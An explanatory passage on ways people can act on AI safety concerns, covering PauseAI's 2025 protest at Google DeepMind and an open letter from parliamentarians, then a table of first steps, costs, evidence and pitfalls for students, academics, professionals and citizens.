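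Hardly anyone has measured the effect of protests about AI. In June 2025 a few dozen supporters of the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Two months later 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. PauseAI organised the letter too, so the demonstration may have contributed little beyond publicity. Protests outside an AI company also reach its staff. Slogans that call them murderers may please a crowd and get on television but put off engineers who were having doubts.

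### First steps for four kinds of people

All four carry a small risk that warnings will attract people to building AI, as they seem to have done with some founders of frontier companies.

| Who | First step | Cost | Strength of evidence | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Take a free BlueDot course, then try a small research project | 25–40 hours, plus a few weekends | Weak: many alumni enter the field, but most already wanted to | Trains for years for a junior job that many others want or that AI can do by then |
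| Academic | Attend an alignment workshop and choose one safety problem close to current work | A day or two, plus travel | Very weak: no published figures on what people do afterwards | Relabels existing research as safety |
| Non-technical professional | Take a governance course, then ask two safety organisations which posts they can't fill | 25–40 hours; later perhaps a pay cut | Weak: the shortage of experienced staff is plausible, but nobody has tested it | Resigns before finding out whether anyone needs their skills |
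| Citizen with an hour a month | Write a personal letter about one bill, and follow it up when the member replies | One hour | Moderate: a randomised experiment, but on a different and easier subject | Sends a form letter, or asks for support for a bill that has lapsed |
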